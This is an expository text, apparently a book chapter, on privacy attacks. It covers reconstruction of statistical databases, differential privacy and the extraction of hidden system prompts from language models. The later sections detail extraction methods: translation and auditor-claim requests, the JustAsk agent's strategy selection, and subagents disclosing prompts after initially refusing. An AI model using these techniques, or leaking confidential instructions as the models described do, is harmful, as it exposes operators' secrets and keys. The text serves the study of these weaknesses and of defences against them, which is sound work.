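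### Auditing a language model's replies

A developer who wanted to audit the bicycle shop's assistant would likewise need one log for all customers. The auditor would also have to work out what each reply reveals about the refund limit. A model's reply doesn't come with an equation that shows this, as a total does, but the auditor could run the same model with other limits in the prompt and compare how likely the reply is under each. It would have to do this for every reply and many possible limits, and small differences in likelihood could still add up over thousands of replies.

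Refusals are the more immediate problem, because a language model that decides whether to refuse has the secret in its context, and its refusals can reveal it. Qwen3 32B's uneven refusals about mental-health diagnoses leaked information this way, and models can also leak a value by avoiding it. An output filter can do the same. If the shop blocks every reply that contains the number 40, a customer can ask the assistant to write the numbers from 1 to 100, one per query, and see which reply is missing.

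A simulatable version would leave the decision to a program that sees the conversation but not the secret. The program would have to block a reply if, for at least one possible limit, that reply would help a user narrow the limit down. Approving or rejecting any refund does that, so the program would send every refund request to a human, whether for 5 euros or 500. The limit would stay secret, but the assistant could no longer use it to grant refunds.

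## Noisy answers, the reconstruction theorem and differential privacy, 2003 to 2010

Rather than refuse queries, an operator can give slightly inaccurate answers to all of them, as in Denning's random sample queries. The errors must be large enough to protect people but small enough to keep the statistics useful. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Dinur and Nissim studied how large the errors must be for this protection.

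Their database holds n secret bits, one per person, such as whether each of Karl's colleagues belongs to a trade union. In each query, the asker chooses a group and asks how many people in it have a 1. The system may change each answer by any amount up to a fixed limit E. The asker knows E and who is in the database, but none of the bits.

### Decoding noisy counts

Suppose the accounts department again consists of Karl, Mia, Eva and Ruth, and the system reports union counts that may be off by one. Each person is either a member or not, so there are 16 possible membership lists. The asker crosses out every list that doesn't fit the answers:

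| Group | Reported count | True count must be | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Eva and Ruth | 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Mia and Eva | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The remaining list has Karl, Mia and Ruth as members, so the true counts were 3, 1 and 1. All three reported counts were wrong, but together they still revealed everyone's status. The asker was lucky with the errors, because exact counts would have left eleven possible lists for an asker who allowed for an error of one.

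The attack in Dinur and Nissim's first result does not depend on chance, because the asker queries every possible group. If the firm has 100 employees and each answer is off by at most 5, the asker can pick any membership list that fits all the answers to within 5. That list will be wrong about at most 20 people.

To see why, suppose the list wrongly shows more than 10 members as non-members. One of the queries covered exactly those people. The true count for that group is more than 10, but the list implies 0. No reported number can be within 5 of both, so the asker would already have crossed out the list, without needing to know which query covered that group. The same argument limits the non-members wrongly shown as members to 10.

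In general, if the error is at most αn, the asker recovers all but 4αn of the bits. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 5% errors, which still let an attacker reconstruct 80% of the secrets. Errors that grow in proportion to the database therefore don't protect it if the proportion is small enough. But the attack takes 2ⁿ queries. For 100 employees that is about 10³⁰ queries, which would take some 40 quadrillion years at a million a second.

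### The fast attack

The second result needs more accurate answers, but only a number of queries proportional to n. The asker chooses groups at random, each with about half the people in it, and treats every unknown bit as a number between 0 and 1. Each answer then constrains the numbers for that group to add up to within E of the reported count. Linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many such constraints, gives a solution quickly. The asker then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

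Allowing fractions makes this fast. Fractions misled the auditor in Shmatikov's union example, but here the asker only needs to be right about most people, and rounding is accurate enough for that.

The attack works because a solution with many wrong bits will give a clearly wrong count for some random group. If the rounded solution is wrong about w people, a random group will contain some of them, and their errors will partly cancel, typically leaving a difference of about √w between the solution's count and the true count. Among enough random groups, at least one will have a difference that large. But a solution that fits all the answers can't be more than 2E away from the true count of any group, so √w is at most a fixed multiple of E, and the number of wrong bits is at most a fixed multiple of E².

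This makes √n the critical size of error. In a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100. If the errors are at most 10, the asker gets at most a fixed multiple of 100 people wrong. If they reach 100, the limit is the same multiple of 10,000, the size of the whole database, so it no longer guarantees any reconstruction.

The attack can't do much better than this. Suppose the operator deletes a random half of the records and doubles every count. The errors are typically around √n, and an asker can only guess the deleted bits, so would expect to get about 75% of all the bits right. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues use this scheme to show that a system can prevent nearly complete reconstruction without preserving privacy, since the scheme may reveal everything about the people whose records it keeps.

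A few very noisy answers don't stop the attack either. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites later work showing that a fast attack still succeeds if three quarters of the answers have small errors, and a slow one if 51% do. The groups don't have to be perfectly random, and counts of people who share several characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can be enough. Some other families of queries are safer. For example, a system can protect people while reporting a histogram, which counts each person in only one category, with much smaller errors.

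### Diffix, a commercial system

The theorem assumes that someone can query random groups, which real systems try to prevent. The company Aircloak promised that its product Diffix, which sat between analysts and a database, would allow unlimited queries with little error. Diffix added a layer of noise for every condition in a query. Someone who selected a random group by listing its members would need a condition for each one, so the noise would grow to about √n.

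Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got round this during a competition that Aircloak ran from December 2017 to May 2018. They knew the client numbers in a table of real Czech bank loans and wanted to find each loan's status. Their queries used arithmetic on the client numbers to pick groups of clients. One query multiplied each client number by 2, raised the result to the power 0.7 and included the client if the third decimal digit was below 5. This single condition selected a seemingly random set of about half the clients. Other multipliers, powers and digits gave other groups.

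The attack used 3,500 queries about each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of the number of loans in each range. The linear program gave the correct answer for all 455 loans.

Cohen and Nissim also simulated the system to see how the number of queries and the amount of noise affected the attack. With 100 records and the same noise, 1,150 queries gave more than 95% accuracy and 2,050 gave more than 99%. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. Every linear program ran in under four seconds on a laptop. In another simulation, they dropped the assumption that the asker knows who is in the database. The attack found 11 of the 12 client numbers present in a range of 100, with no false positives.

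Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman broke the new version using a table of taxi rides. The latitude where a ride began did not count as identifying, because many rows recorded it as zero, but its last digits were random enough to select groups. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports over 95% accuracy on whether passengers paid by card or cash. The team also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a test column by attacking one digit at a time. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which, like the earlier repair, blocked one way of choosing groups but left the answers just as accurate.

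### TableBuilder, a census tool

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) lets users make tables from census data with an online tool, TableBuilder, which adds noise within a fixed range and returns small counts as zero. The noise is the same whenever the same people make up a count, so rewording a query reveals nothing more. This closes the loophole Denning worried about in random sample queries.

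Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found another. To learn the exact number of men in a suburb, an asker divides the age groups into two sets, requests the number of men in each set and adds the two answers. The true total is the same for every division, but the people in each set change, so each answer gets new noise. Twelve age groups can be divided in 2,047 ways. If the noise in each answer is at most 2 in either direction, the average total over 200 divisions is typically off by about 0.14, and rounding it gives the true number. To find the count for one age group, the asker estimates the total with and without that group and subtracts.

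For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar attacked a copy of the algorithm loaded with synthetic data instead of the real census. They recovered all 107 counts in a column, including six that the system had suppressed, using 400 queries per count against noise of up to 2. They also tried records extracted from the 1994 US census and recovered 93% of 111 counts, using 500 queries per count against noise of up to 5.

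In *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019), the bureau called the researchers' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It argued that TableBuilder doesn't contain the entire census, that users have to register, and that staff watch for suspicious patterns of use. A month later, in *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019), it wrote that it had taken measures against the weakness. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified* knew of no evidence that anyone's privacy had suffered. Neither the bureau nor the spokesperson disputed in these statements that the averaging works. The bureau's argument depends on noticing an attacker before the 400th query, which is a different kind of protection from the noise.

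Asghar and Kaafar calculated that noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries to withstand their attack, so noise drawn from a fixed range eventually fails, however wide the range is.

### Does reconstruction matter in practice?

Some statisticians think the danger is smaller than these results suggest. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, accepts the theorem but points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. An attacker who finds one of them can't tell which of its records are real. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer had made a similar case against the US Census Bureau in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023). If they are right, operators may be giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

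The theorem doesn't require a unique solution, because under its conditions every database that fits the answers is close to the true one, so the attacker can pick any of them. The objection is stronger when the published answers are few or very noisy, because the theorem then guarantees little.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables that the Census Bureau had published. For 70% of inhabited census blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the tables, and an outsider could verify this without seeing any confidential data. The records gave sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The bureau had swapped some households between places before making the tables, so a perfect reconstruction could still be wrong about a particular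 person. To measure how often this happened, Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people in these blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. An attacker could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

Where many solutions exist, they may still agree about some people. After the second answer in the union example, two lists were left, and Karl and Mia were members in both. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, applied this idea to census tables about households, where no block they tested had a unique solution. Their program collected statements that were true in 100 different solutions, then searched for any further solution that would make a statement false. If there was none, the statement had to be true. In about 40% of blocks, the published tables singled out at least one household with certainty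 on eight of its ten characteristics. One was a white Hispanic woman aged between 65 and 75 who lived alone and owned her home in Baldwin County, Alabama, without a mortgage. (The test data were the bureau's synthetic version of the census, so she isn't a real person.)

The dispute is less settled for records that are only probably right. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues rank reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) report experiments in which an attacker could not use the ranking to find real people.

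Critics also doubt that anyone would be harmed by the release of an age or a race. *Research highlights*, by a privacy consultant who writes as Ted, points to two studies of how such data could cause harm. Keyes and Flaxman showed that comparing two reconstructions from different years could expose transgender people. Steed, Qing and Wu showed that public statistics could reveal which families in subsidised housing have more members than their lease allows. Both studies describe risks rather than known cases of harm. But when the harm from an answer depends on what someone later combines it with, an operator can't judge that harm by looking at the answer alone.

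### Differential privacy

Repairing one attack at a time gives an operator no way of knowing whether the next one will work. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a promise about the answers themselves, whatever anyone does with them. It compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one protected unit, for example Karl's record. A randomised method M of answering queries has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

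Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

In words, changing one person's record can't make any output much more or much less likely. The number ε, the Greek letter epsilon, sets how much "much" is. Suppose a colleague knows every other record in the firm and thinks there is a 50% chance that Karl earns more than 50,000 euros. The answers can change that estimate only so far:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest the estimate can go |
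|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 1.76 | 5.8 times | 85% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

Differential privacy assumes from the start the well-informed asker who defeated the query auditors.

Differential privacy is sufficient for safety but not necessary. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) notes that a system without this guarantee may still be safe, and that showing it to be unsafe usually takes an actual attack. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of reconstruction that covers every case people would recognise as reconstruction.

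### The Laplace mechanism

The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The probability density of an error x is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

One person can change a count by at most 1. If Karl's salary changes the true count from 0 to 1, the curve shifts right by 1. Its height at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

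With ε = 0.1, the average size of the error is 10, and one answer in twenty is off by more than 30. The colleague who asks how many men in accounts earn more than 50,000 euros might get 7 or −12, and could infer little from either about whether the true count is 1 or 0. So the system can answer queries about a single person, and the operator no longer needs a minimum group size. An error of 30 hardly matters in a city with 200,000 employees, but it would ruin most statistics in Karl's firm, so the noise is a real limitation for small databases.

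Totals need more noise than counts, in proportion to the largest amount one person can add to the total. If the operator caps salaries at 200,000 euros, the noise on the total salary is 200,000 times as large as the noise on a count with the same ε.

### Adding up the losses

The main problem is how the privacy losses from many noisy answers combine, which researchers call composition. By the basic rule, k answers that each have a privacy loss of ε have a total loss of at most kε, because each answer changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε and the factors multiply. This is true even if the asker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

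The rule limits what an attack can reveal, even if the operator doesn't recognise it or has never heard of that kind of attack. The tracker that revealed Karl's salary bracket took seven answers. At ε = 0.01 each, they would add up to 0.07, which could raise a 50% estimate to at most 52%.

For long series of queries, the basic rule is too pessimistic. A thousand answers at ε = 0.01 cost 10, and the table above shows that a loss of 10 allows near certainty. But that would require all 1,000 errors to point the same way. In reality, some answers make it look slightly more likely that Karl earns over 50,000 euros and others slightly less, and most of the effect cancels. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter rule, now called advanced composition. Except with a small probability δ, the total loss is at most

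ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The square root comes from the cancelling, as in a random walk, where 1,000 steps in random directions end much closer to the start than 1,000 steps in one direction. The other term is a slow drift that arises because the answers point towards the truth on average. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, the square-root term is 1.66 and the drift is 0.10, so the total is about 1.76 instead of 10. An estimate that starts at 50% can reach about 85%, with a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails.

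The general form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which weakens the definition slightly. The basic rule is still better for short series. With these values, it gives the lower total for up to 28 answers.

Advanced composition also permits more accurate answers. At ε = 0.01, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 141, whereas the basic rule would require about 800 for the same total of 1.76. Even with the smaller noise, an asker who sends one query 1,000 times and averages the answers is typically off by about 4.5, which is too much to tell a count of 1 from a count of 0.

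For a fixed total privacy loss, noise has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of queries, the same rate that Asghar and Kaafar found for their attack. With about n queries, the noise is about √n, the level at which Dinur and Nissim's fast attack stops working. Apart from constant factors, differential privacy requires little more noise on such queries than an operator needs to prevent reconstruction.

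Adding noise reduces accuracy less when the database is much larger than the number of queries. Dwork and Nissim (2004), in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, observed that keeping the number of queries this low was becoming realistic as databases grew. With a million records and 1,000 queries, noise of 141 is smaller than the error statisticians would accept from random sampling.

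### When the budget runs out

An operator who uses differential privacy sets a limit on the total privacy loss, called the privacy budget, and deducts the loss from each answer. Once the budget is used up, the system has to stop answering new queries. It can still repeat old answers, and anyone can use them in further calculations, because neither uses the confidential data again. If the operator fixes the loss for each answer in advance, the asker can predict every refusal, as with a simulatable auditor.

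An operator who wants to answer more queries can add more noise from the start or accept a larger total privacy loss. If the records haven't changed, earlier losses still count even when the operator resets the budget every month. Under advanced composition, the total grows more slowly but still grows, and 100,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of about 27. One budget has to cover everyone who might share their answers.

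Users of official statistics dislike such limits. Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on differential privacy, partly because agencies that use it can't publish an essentially unlimited number of statistics. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US Census Bureau, reply in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that every effective method has this limit. Answering arbitrarily many queries accurately is equivalent to publishing the data. The limit comes from Dinur and Nissim's theorem, and differential privacy only makes it visible in advance. The theorem doesn't settle how large ε should be, which remains a choice between accuracy and protection.

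### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much the answers can reveal because a person's record was included, but not what they reveal about that person through other people's records. Suppose noisy statistics for a region show that 95% of accountants earn more than 50,000 euros. Karl is an accountant there, so his colleague concludes that he probably does too. The statistics would have been almost the same without Karl's record, so the guarantee holds, even if Karl would rather his colleague had not found out. Jarmin and colleagues argue that such inferences are what statistics are for and shouldn't count as breaches of confidentiality.

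Facts that appear in many records are also less well protected. If a fact affects m protected units, the bound on the loss is mε. Suppose the protected unit is a single email and Lena's alarm code appears in 100 of them, because every reply quotes the first message. An ε of 0.1 per email then allows a loss of up to 10 for the code. The odds on the right code could rise by a factor of 22,000, enough to make it more likely than not even if it started as one of 10,000 equally likely codes. The operator can make Lena's whole mailbox the protected unit instead, but then the answers need far more noise.

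The bicycle shop's refund limit is an extreme case because every refund decision the assistant makes depends on it. Protecting each customer's conversation would not protect the limit. To protect the limit itself, the assistant would have to be almost equally likely to approve a 60-euro refund whether the limit is 40 or 90 euros. A count can hide one person's contribution among thousands of others, but a refund decision depends on a single number. Noise strong enough to hide that number, whether added to the decision or to the model's word probabilities, would also stop the assistant from applying the limit.

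## Asking a language model for its hidden prompt, 2022 to 2026

The bicycle shop's assistant can't both use its refund limit and hide it by adding noise, so the shop has to rely on the instruction not to mention the limit. The simplest way to test such an instruction is to ask the model for its prompt.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro tried to make language models abandon their task for one the attacker chose, and to make them print their prompts. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the first attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the second 28.6%. Less powerful models resisted better, probably because they were worse at following any instructions, including the attacker's.

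Three months later, Stanford student Kevin Liu got a commercial product, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, to reveal its instructions and its codename, Sydney, according to the OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). Willison (2023), a software blogger, quoted some of the leaked rules, which barred the chatbot from disclosing the name Sydney and required it to turn down anyone who asked for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

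At first, outsiders couldn't be sure that the text was real, since a language model can invent a convincing set of instructions. On 14 February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2023) found that the codename had already appeared in public in November 2022, when a user in India complained about a chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's support forum.

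### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Most companies don't confirm leaks, so an adversary needs another way to check them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito developed one in the first systematic measurement of prompt extraction. They placed 853 prompts, whose text they knew, in the contexts of 11 models. The attack used five handwritten requests and 100 GPT-4 rewordings of them, and recovering one prompt cost less than a dollar. All the requests were fixed in advance, so the attack was not adaptive.

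The attack's best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's words in 68% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, and reproduced every sentence exactly in 43% to 74% of cases. These prompts included no instruction to keep them secret.

The adversary has up to 105 replies per prompt and still has to decide which one to believe. The method relies on a real prompt staying the same across replies, whereas an invented one will probably change each time. If four replies from the bicycle shop's assistant mention a limit of 40 euros and a fifth mentions free helmets, the model probably invented the helmets.

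Zhang and colleagues quantified this idea by training a small language model to predict how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, given other extractions from the same target. They trained it on 16,000 extractions from a separate set of known prompts. The order of the other extractions can affect the prediction, so they averaged predictions over several orders. They took the extraction with the highest prediction as their guess and counted it as confident if the prediction was above 90%.

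For every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B, more than 90% of confident guesses were right on all three collections of prompts. For Alpaca-7B, the figure was 80%. An adversary who has never seen the real prompt can therefore usually tell when the attack has worked. Training matters because it fits the estimator to the level of agreement typical of a real prompt.

The researchers could not check their guesses this way on commercial services, so they asked Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3 for their prompts in other languages, translated the replies back into English and compared them. Bing Chat revealed its prompt in Japanese but not in English, probably because of a filter on its output.

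Zhang and colleagues could compare the prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with a version that was already public. The replies in different languages agreed with one another. They all lacked the same three sentences of the public version and contained one sentence that was not in it. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime. The agreement between the replies can't confirm this, because a model that always left out the same sentences would also give matching replies.

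A recovered prompt can also reveal which model a service runs on. The researchers gave their guess at the prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose replies most resembled the service's. They identified the correct model for 43 of 60 test services. Knowing this would help an adversary who wants to practice on the same public model, as in the attack by Fairoze and colleagues.

### JustAsk, an agent that chooses its approach

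In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues released JustAsk, an AI agent that queries language models for their hidden prompts. They revised the study in June and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The study began when they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own prompt and those of its subagents, which are helpers with separate instructions. Claude Code disclosed its own prompt at once. The subagents refused at first but disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy on them.

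JustAsk chooses among 28 kinds of approach. Fourteen consist of a single message, such as a question about the model's guidelines, a claim to be an auditor or a request for a translation. The other fourteen work up to the request over several turns, for instance by starting with a small question or an unrelated task. A turn is one message and the reply to it. The researchers wrote the list by hand and it never changes, so the agent learns only which approach to try next on a given model. It picks the one with the highest value of

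r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the approach's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts with all approaches. The second term favours approaches that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose it has made ten attempts. An approach that worked three times out of six scores 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38. One that failed on its only attempt scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent gives it another chance.

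Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The agent had 20 attempts per model but rarely needed them all. It met the success criterion on the first attempt for about 85% of the models, so learning which approach to use can have mattered for only about one model in seven.

| Type of model | Number | Average turns |
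|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through the developer's service | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open-weight, which anyone can download | 23 | 2.4 |
| Versions retrained by the user community | 6 | 1.3 |

OpenAI's GPT models took the most messages to reveal their hidden prompts. Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the money that large companies spend on safety, which would mean that this spending increased the number of messages needed by about three.

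All 41 models scored at least 0.7, the threshold for agreement between attempts. The score is the average of two embedding similarities, one between repeated uses of the same approach and one between different approaches.

### What the 100% measures

For most of these models, the researchers did not know what text, if any, the provider had placed in the context. A model with an empty system prompt can still describe itself, because it learned in training how an assistant behaves. It will probably give much the same description each time, and the criterion will count that description as a recovered prompt.

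Zheng and colleagues explain their measure with an example of two texts whose similarity is 0.891, which they treat as a successful extraction with high confidence. In both texts, an assistant names the company that made it, lists principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and mentions that it declines harmful requests. This is a problem because, apart from the company's name, either text would fit almost any assistant on the market.

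Zheng and colleagues graded 46 texts, from the 41 models and five Claude Code agents. Only one text (2%), from xAI's Grok, contained actual prompt text. Another 29% described specific rules and priorities, and the remaining 68% were generic. Avoiding harm is mentioned in 96% of the texts and being helpful in 91%, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that the industry has converged on the same principles. The figures would look similar if the models were just describing their training.

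Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, and six of those never named the right one. A company is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own system prompt, so these answers probably came from training data that other companies' models had produced. Step3, a model from the company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the approach. Its agreement score was still 0.77, well above the threshold for success. A score that stays this high despite contradictory answers about the developer would probably barely change if a refund limit were wrong.

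A fairer test would compare each score with the similarity between descriptions from two unrelated models. If such pairs also scored 0.75, a threshold of 0.7 would not distinguish a real match from an unrelated pair.

JustAsk did recover real prompts in some cases. Its text for Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. For Claude Code, the researchers compared their results first with prompts taken from the program's files, and then with source code that leaked in March 2026. Their website, *System Prompt Open* (2026), reports an accuracy of 85% to 95%, although one of the extracted prompts lacked two sections and about 40% of the detailed points on code style. But Grok and Claude Code were among the systems that disclosed the most, so their results are weak evidence about the models that resisted for longer and then gave a general description.

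### Tests with known prompts

Zheng and colleagues also ran tests with a known prompt on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. They measured both agreement and similarity to the true prompt at three points in a conversation with each model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94, which they present as proof that agreement is a reliable sign of accuracy.

But agreement was higher than accuracy, measured as similarity to the true prompt, in all twelve measurements. Three of the models had agreement scores near the threshold, between 0.70 and 0.75, while their similarity to the true prompt was only 0.58 to 0.65. Both scores rise as a conversation goes on. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity to the true prompt went from 0.35 after two turns to 0.58 after five and 0.87 after eight. This shared rise would produce a strong correlation between the scores even if agreement were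 poor at separating real prompts from generic ones.

A second test compared three levels of defence. The first had no protective instruction. The second added one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The third added about 2,500 characters that described the kinds of approach JustAsk uses and told the model to refuse if it recognised one. The numbers are similarities to the true prompt, so lower is better for the defender:

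| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average by 6%, though Claude Opus 4.5's score rose slightly. The detailed warning lowered the average by 18%. That test favoured the defender, who had the attacker's complete list of approaches. A real developer would have to guess some of them.

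It is hard to tell how much of the prompt leaked at any of these levels. Zheng and colleagues built the "known" prompts from descriptions that the same models had given of themselves in the earlier experiment, so a model with an empty context would probably still produce a text quite similar to the "secret" one. If it scored 0.55 that way, 0.587 would be close to complete protection, whereas a score of 0.2 would mean the warning had failed badly. The scores can still be used to compare the defences, and by that comparison the plain instruction does very little.

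Zheng and colleagues chose this measure after a stricter one failed. Earlier versions of the test hid specific secrets in the prompts, such as passwords for other services, but they found these secrets "impractical to extract" and dropped them. They also argue that real prompts rarely contain such secrets, although the bicycle shop's prompt does.

### Applications in use

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications already in public use, 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent them requests collected from security forums, and 1,064 of the applications leaked their hidden prompts. The share that leaked ranged from 81% to 93.5% by platform.

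When the researchers could reach the developer, they asked whether the prompt was genuine. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and accepted the prompt only if at least seven replies agreed in content and two people who read the logs independently were both convinced. This second test is stricter than JustAsk's criterion because a human reader can reject a description that would fit any assistant. It still relies on agreement between replies to the same request, so a model that kept producing the same false prompt could pass.

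About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 550, had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. This alone doesn't show how well such instructions work, because the applications that did not leak may have had them more often. But even if all 136 of those applications had one, about 550 of the roughly 690 applications with an instruction, or some 80%, still leaked.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in open models' attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attacks, attention moved from the protective instruction towards the adversary's request during the first part of the reply. The instruction stayed in the context but had less and less effect on what the model wrote.

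Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked. Developers' names, addresses or other personal details appeared in 2.9% of them, and passwords or similar access codes in 1.6%. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a paid map service. Anyone who extracted the key could have used the service at the developer's expense.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a similar finding from 2025 that 92.2% of 14,904 custom assistants built on ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

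### A random code in 363 models

Serpa and colleagues avoided the question of whether an extracted prompt was genuine by giving each model a random code of 16 letters and digits and ordering it never to reveal the code in any form. The code had about 95 bits of entropy, so no model could produce it by guessing or by describing a typical assistant, and any reply that contained it was a leak.

The targets were all 363 text models on OpenRouter on 6 October 2026, excluding duplicates. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A human researcher directed the agent part of the time. Software between the agent and the targets blacked out the code, so the agent learned only whether it had succeeded and could not carry the answer from one model to the next.

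The code leaked from 296 models, or 86% of those that could be tested. Another 17 could not be tested, mostly because they had been withdrawn or did not produce text. The models that leaked it included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Zheng and colleagues had used in their tests with known prompts. A different attack could evidently extract the specific secrets that had seemed impractical to extract in those tests.

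About four in five of the successful requests asked the model to translate, reword, adapt or reformat its instructions rather than asking for the code itself, and the models included the code in their answers. The order to protect the code explicitly prohibited revealing it through translation, yet 116 models included it when the agent asked for their instructions in French. A model that recognises a direct request for a secret may still treat a translation request as routine work.

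The agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once the code had leaked. It therefore tried later approaches only on models that hadn't leaked the code under earlier ones, so these counts can't be used to rank the approaches.

Fifty models never revealed the code, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and all the GPT-6 models on the list. In the last stage of the campaign, the researcher directed the agent, and about 2,700 conversations with 68 models produced one more leak. In 2022, the weaker models had resisted better, and Zhang and colleagues still found a slight tendency for more capable models to leak more. By October 2026, many of the strongest models were among those that never revealed the code, probably in part because developers now train models to rank system prompts above users' requests. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did reveal it, however,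 although their predecessor GPT-5 did not.

Serpa and colleagues warn against treating the 50 as secure. All 50 faced the same attacker, whose own underlying model was one of the 296 that leaked. A more capable agent, or one with more time, might do better. The code was also easy to guard because an assistant has no reason to use a meaningless string in its work, whereas the shop's assistant has to apply its refund limit in every conversation about a refund.

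The test also counted only exact copies of the code, so a reply that revealed half of it, or an altered form of it, counted as a failure for the attacker. One of the 50 models, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, leaked part of its code. The researchers also noticed differences in its refusals that an attacker might use to test guesses about the code. The test counted this model as having protected its code, but an attacker might still be able to reconstruct the code by combining the refusals.

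## Inferring a hidden prompt from ordinary answers, 2023 to 2026

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for its prompt, but a bicycle shop's assistant still has to answer questions about bicycles and refunds, and the hidden prompt affects those answers. Language model inversion is the attempt to recover a model's input text from its ordinary output.

### Reading the probabilities

Morris and colleagues introduced the problem in *Language Model Inversion*. They first tested how far into a text a single word affects a model's predictions. In 100 texts from Wikipedia, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's probabilities for later words. Further into the text, the probabilities of likely words hardly changed, but those of unlikely words still differed slightly.

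A second model, the inverter, was trained to turn one list of probabilities back into a prompt, using 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 had computed for the next token. The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly for Llama 2 and 23% for Llama 2 Chat, the version trained for conversation. A similar inverter that instead read a sample of the answer text recovered none exactly.

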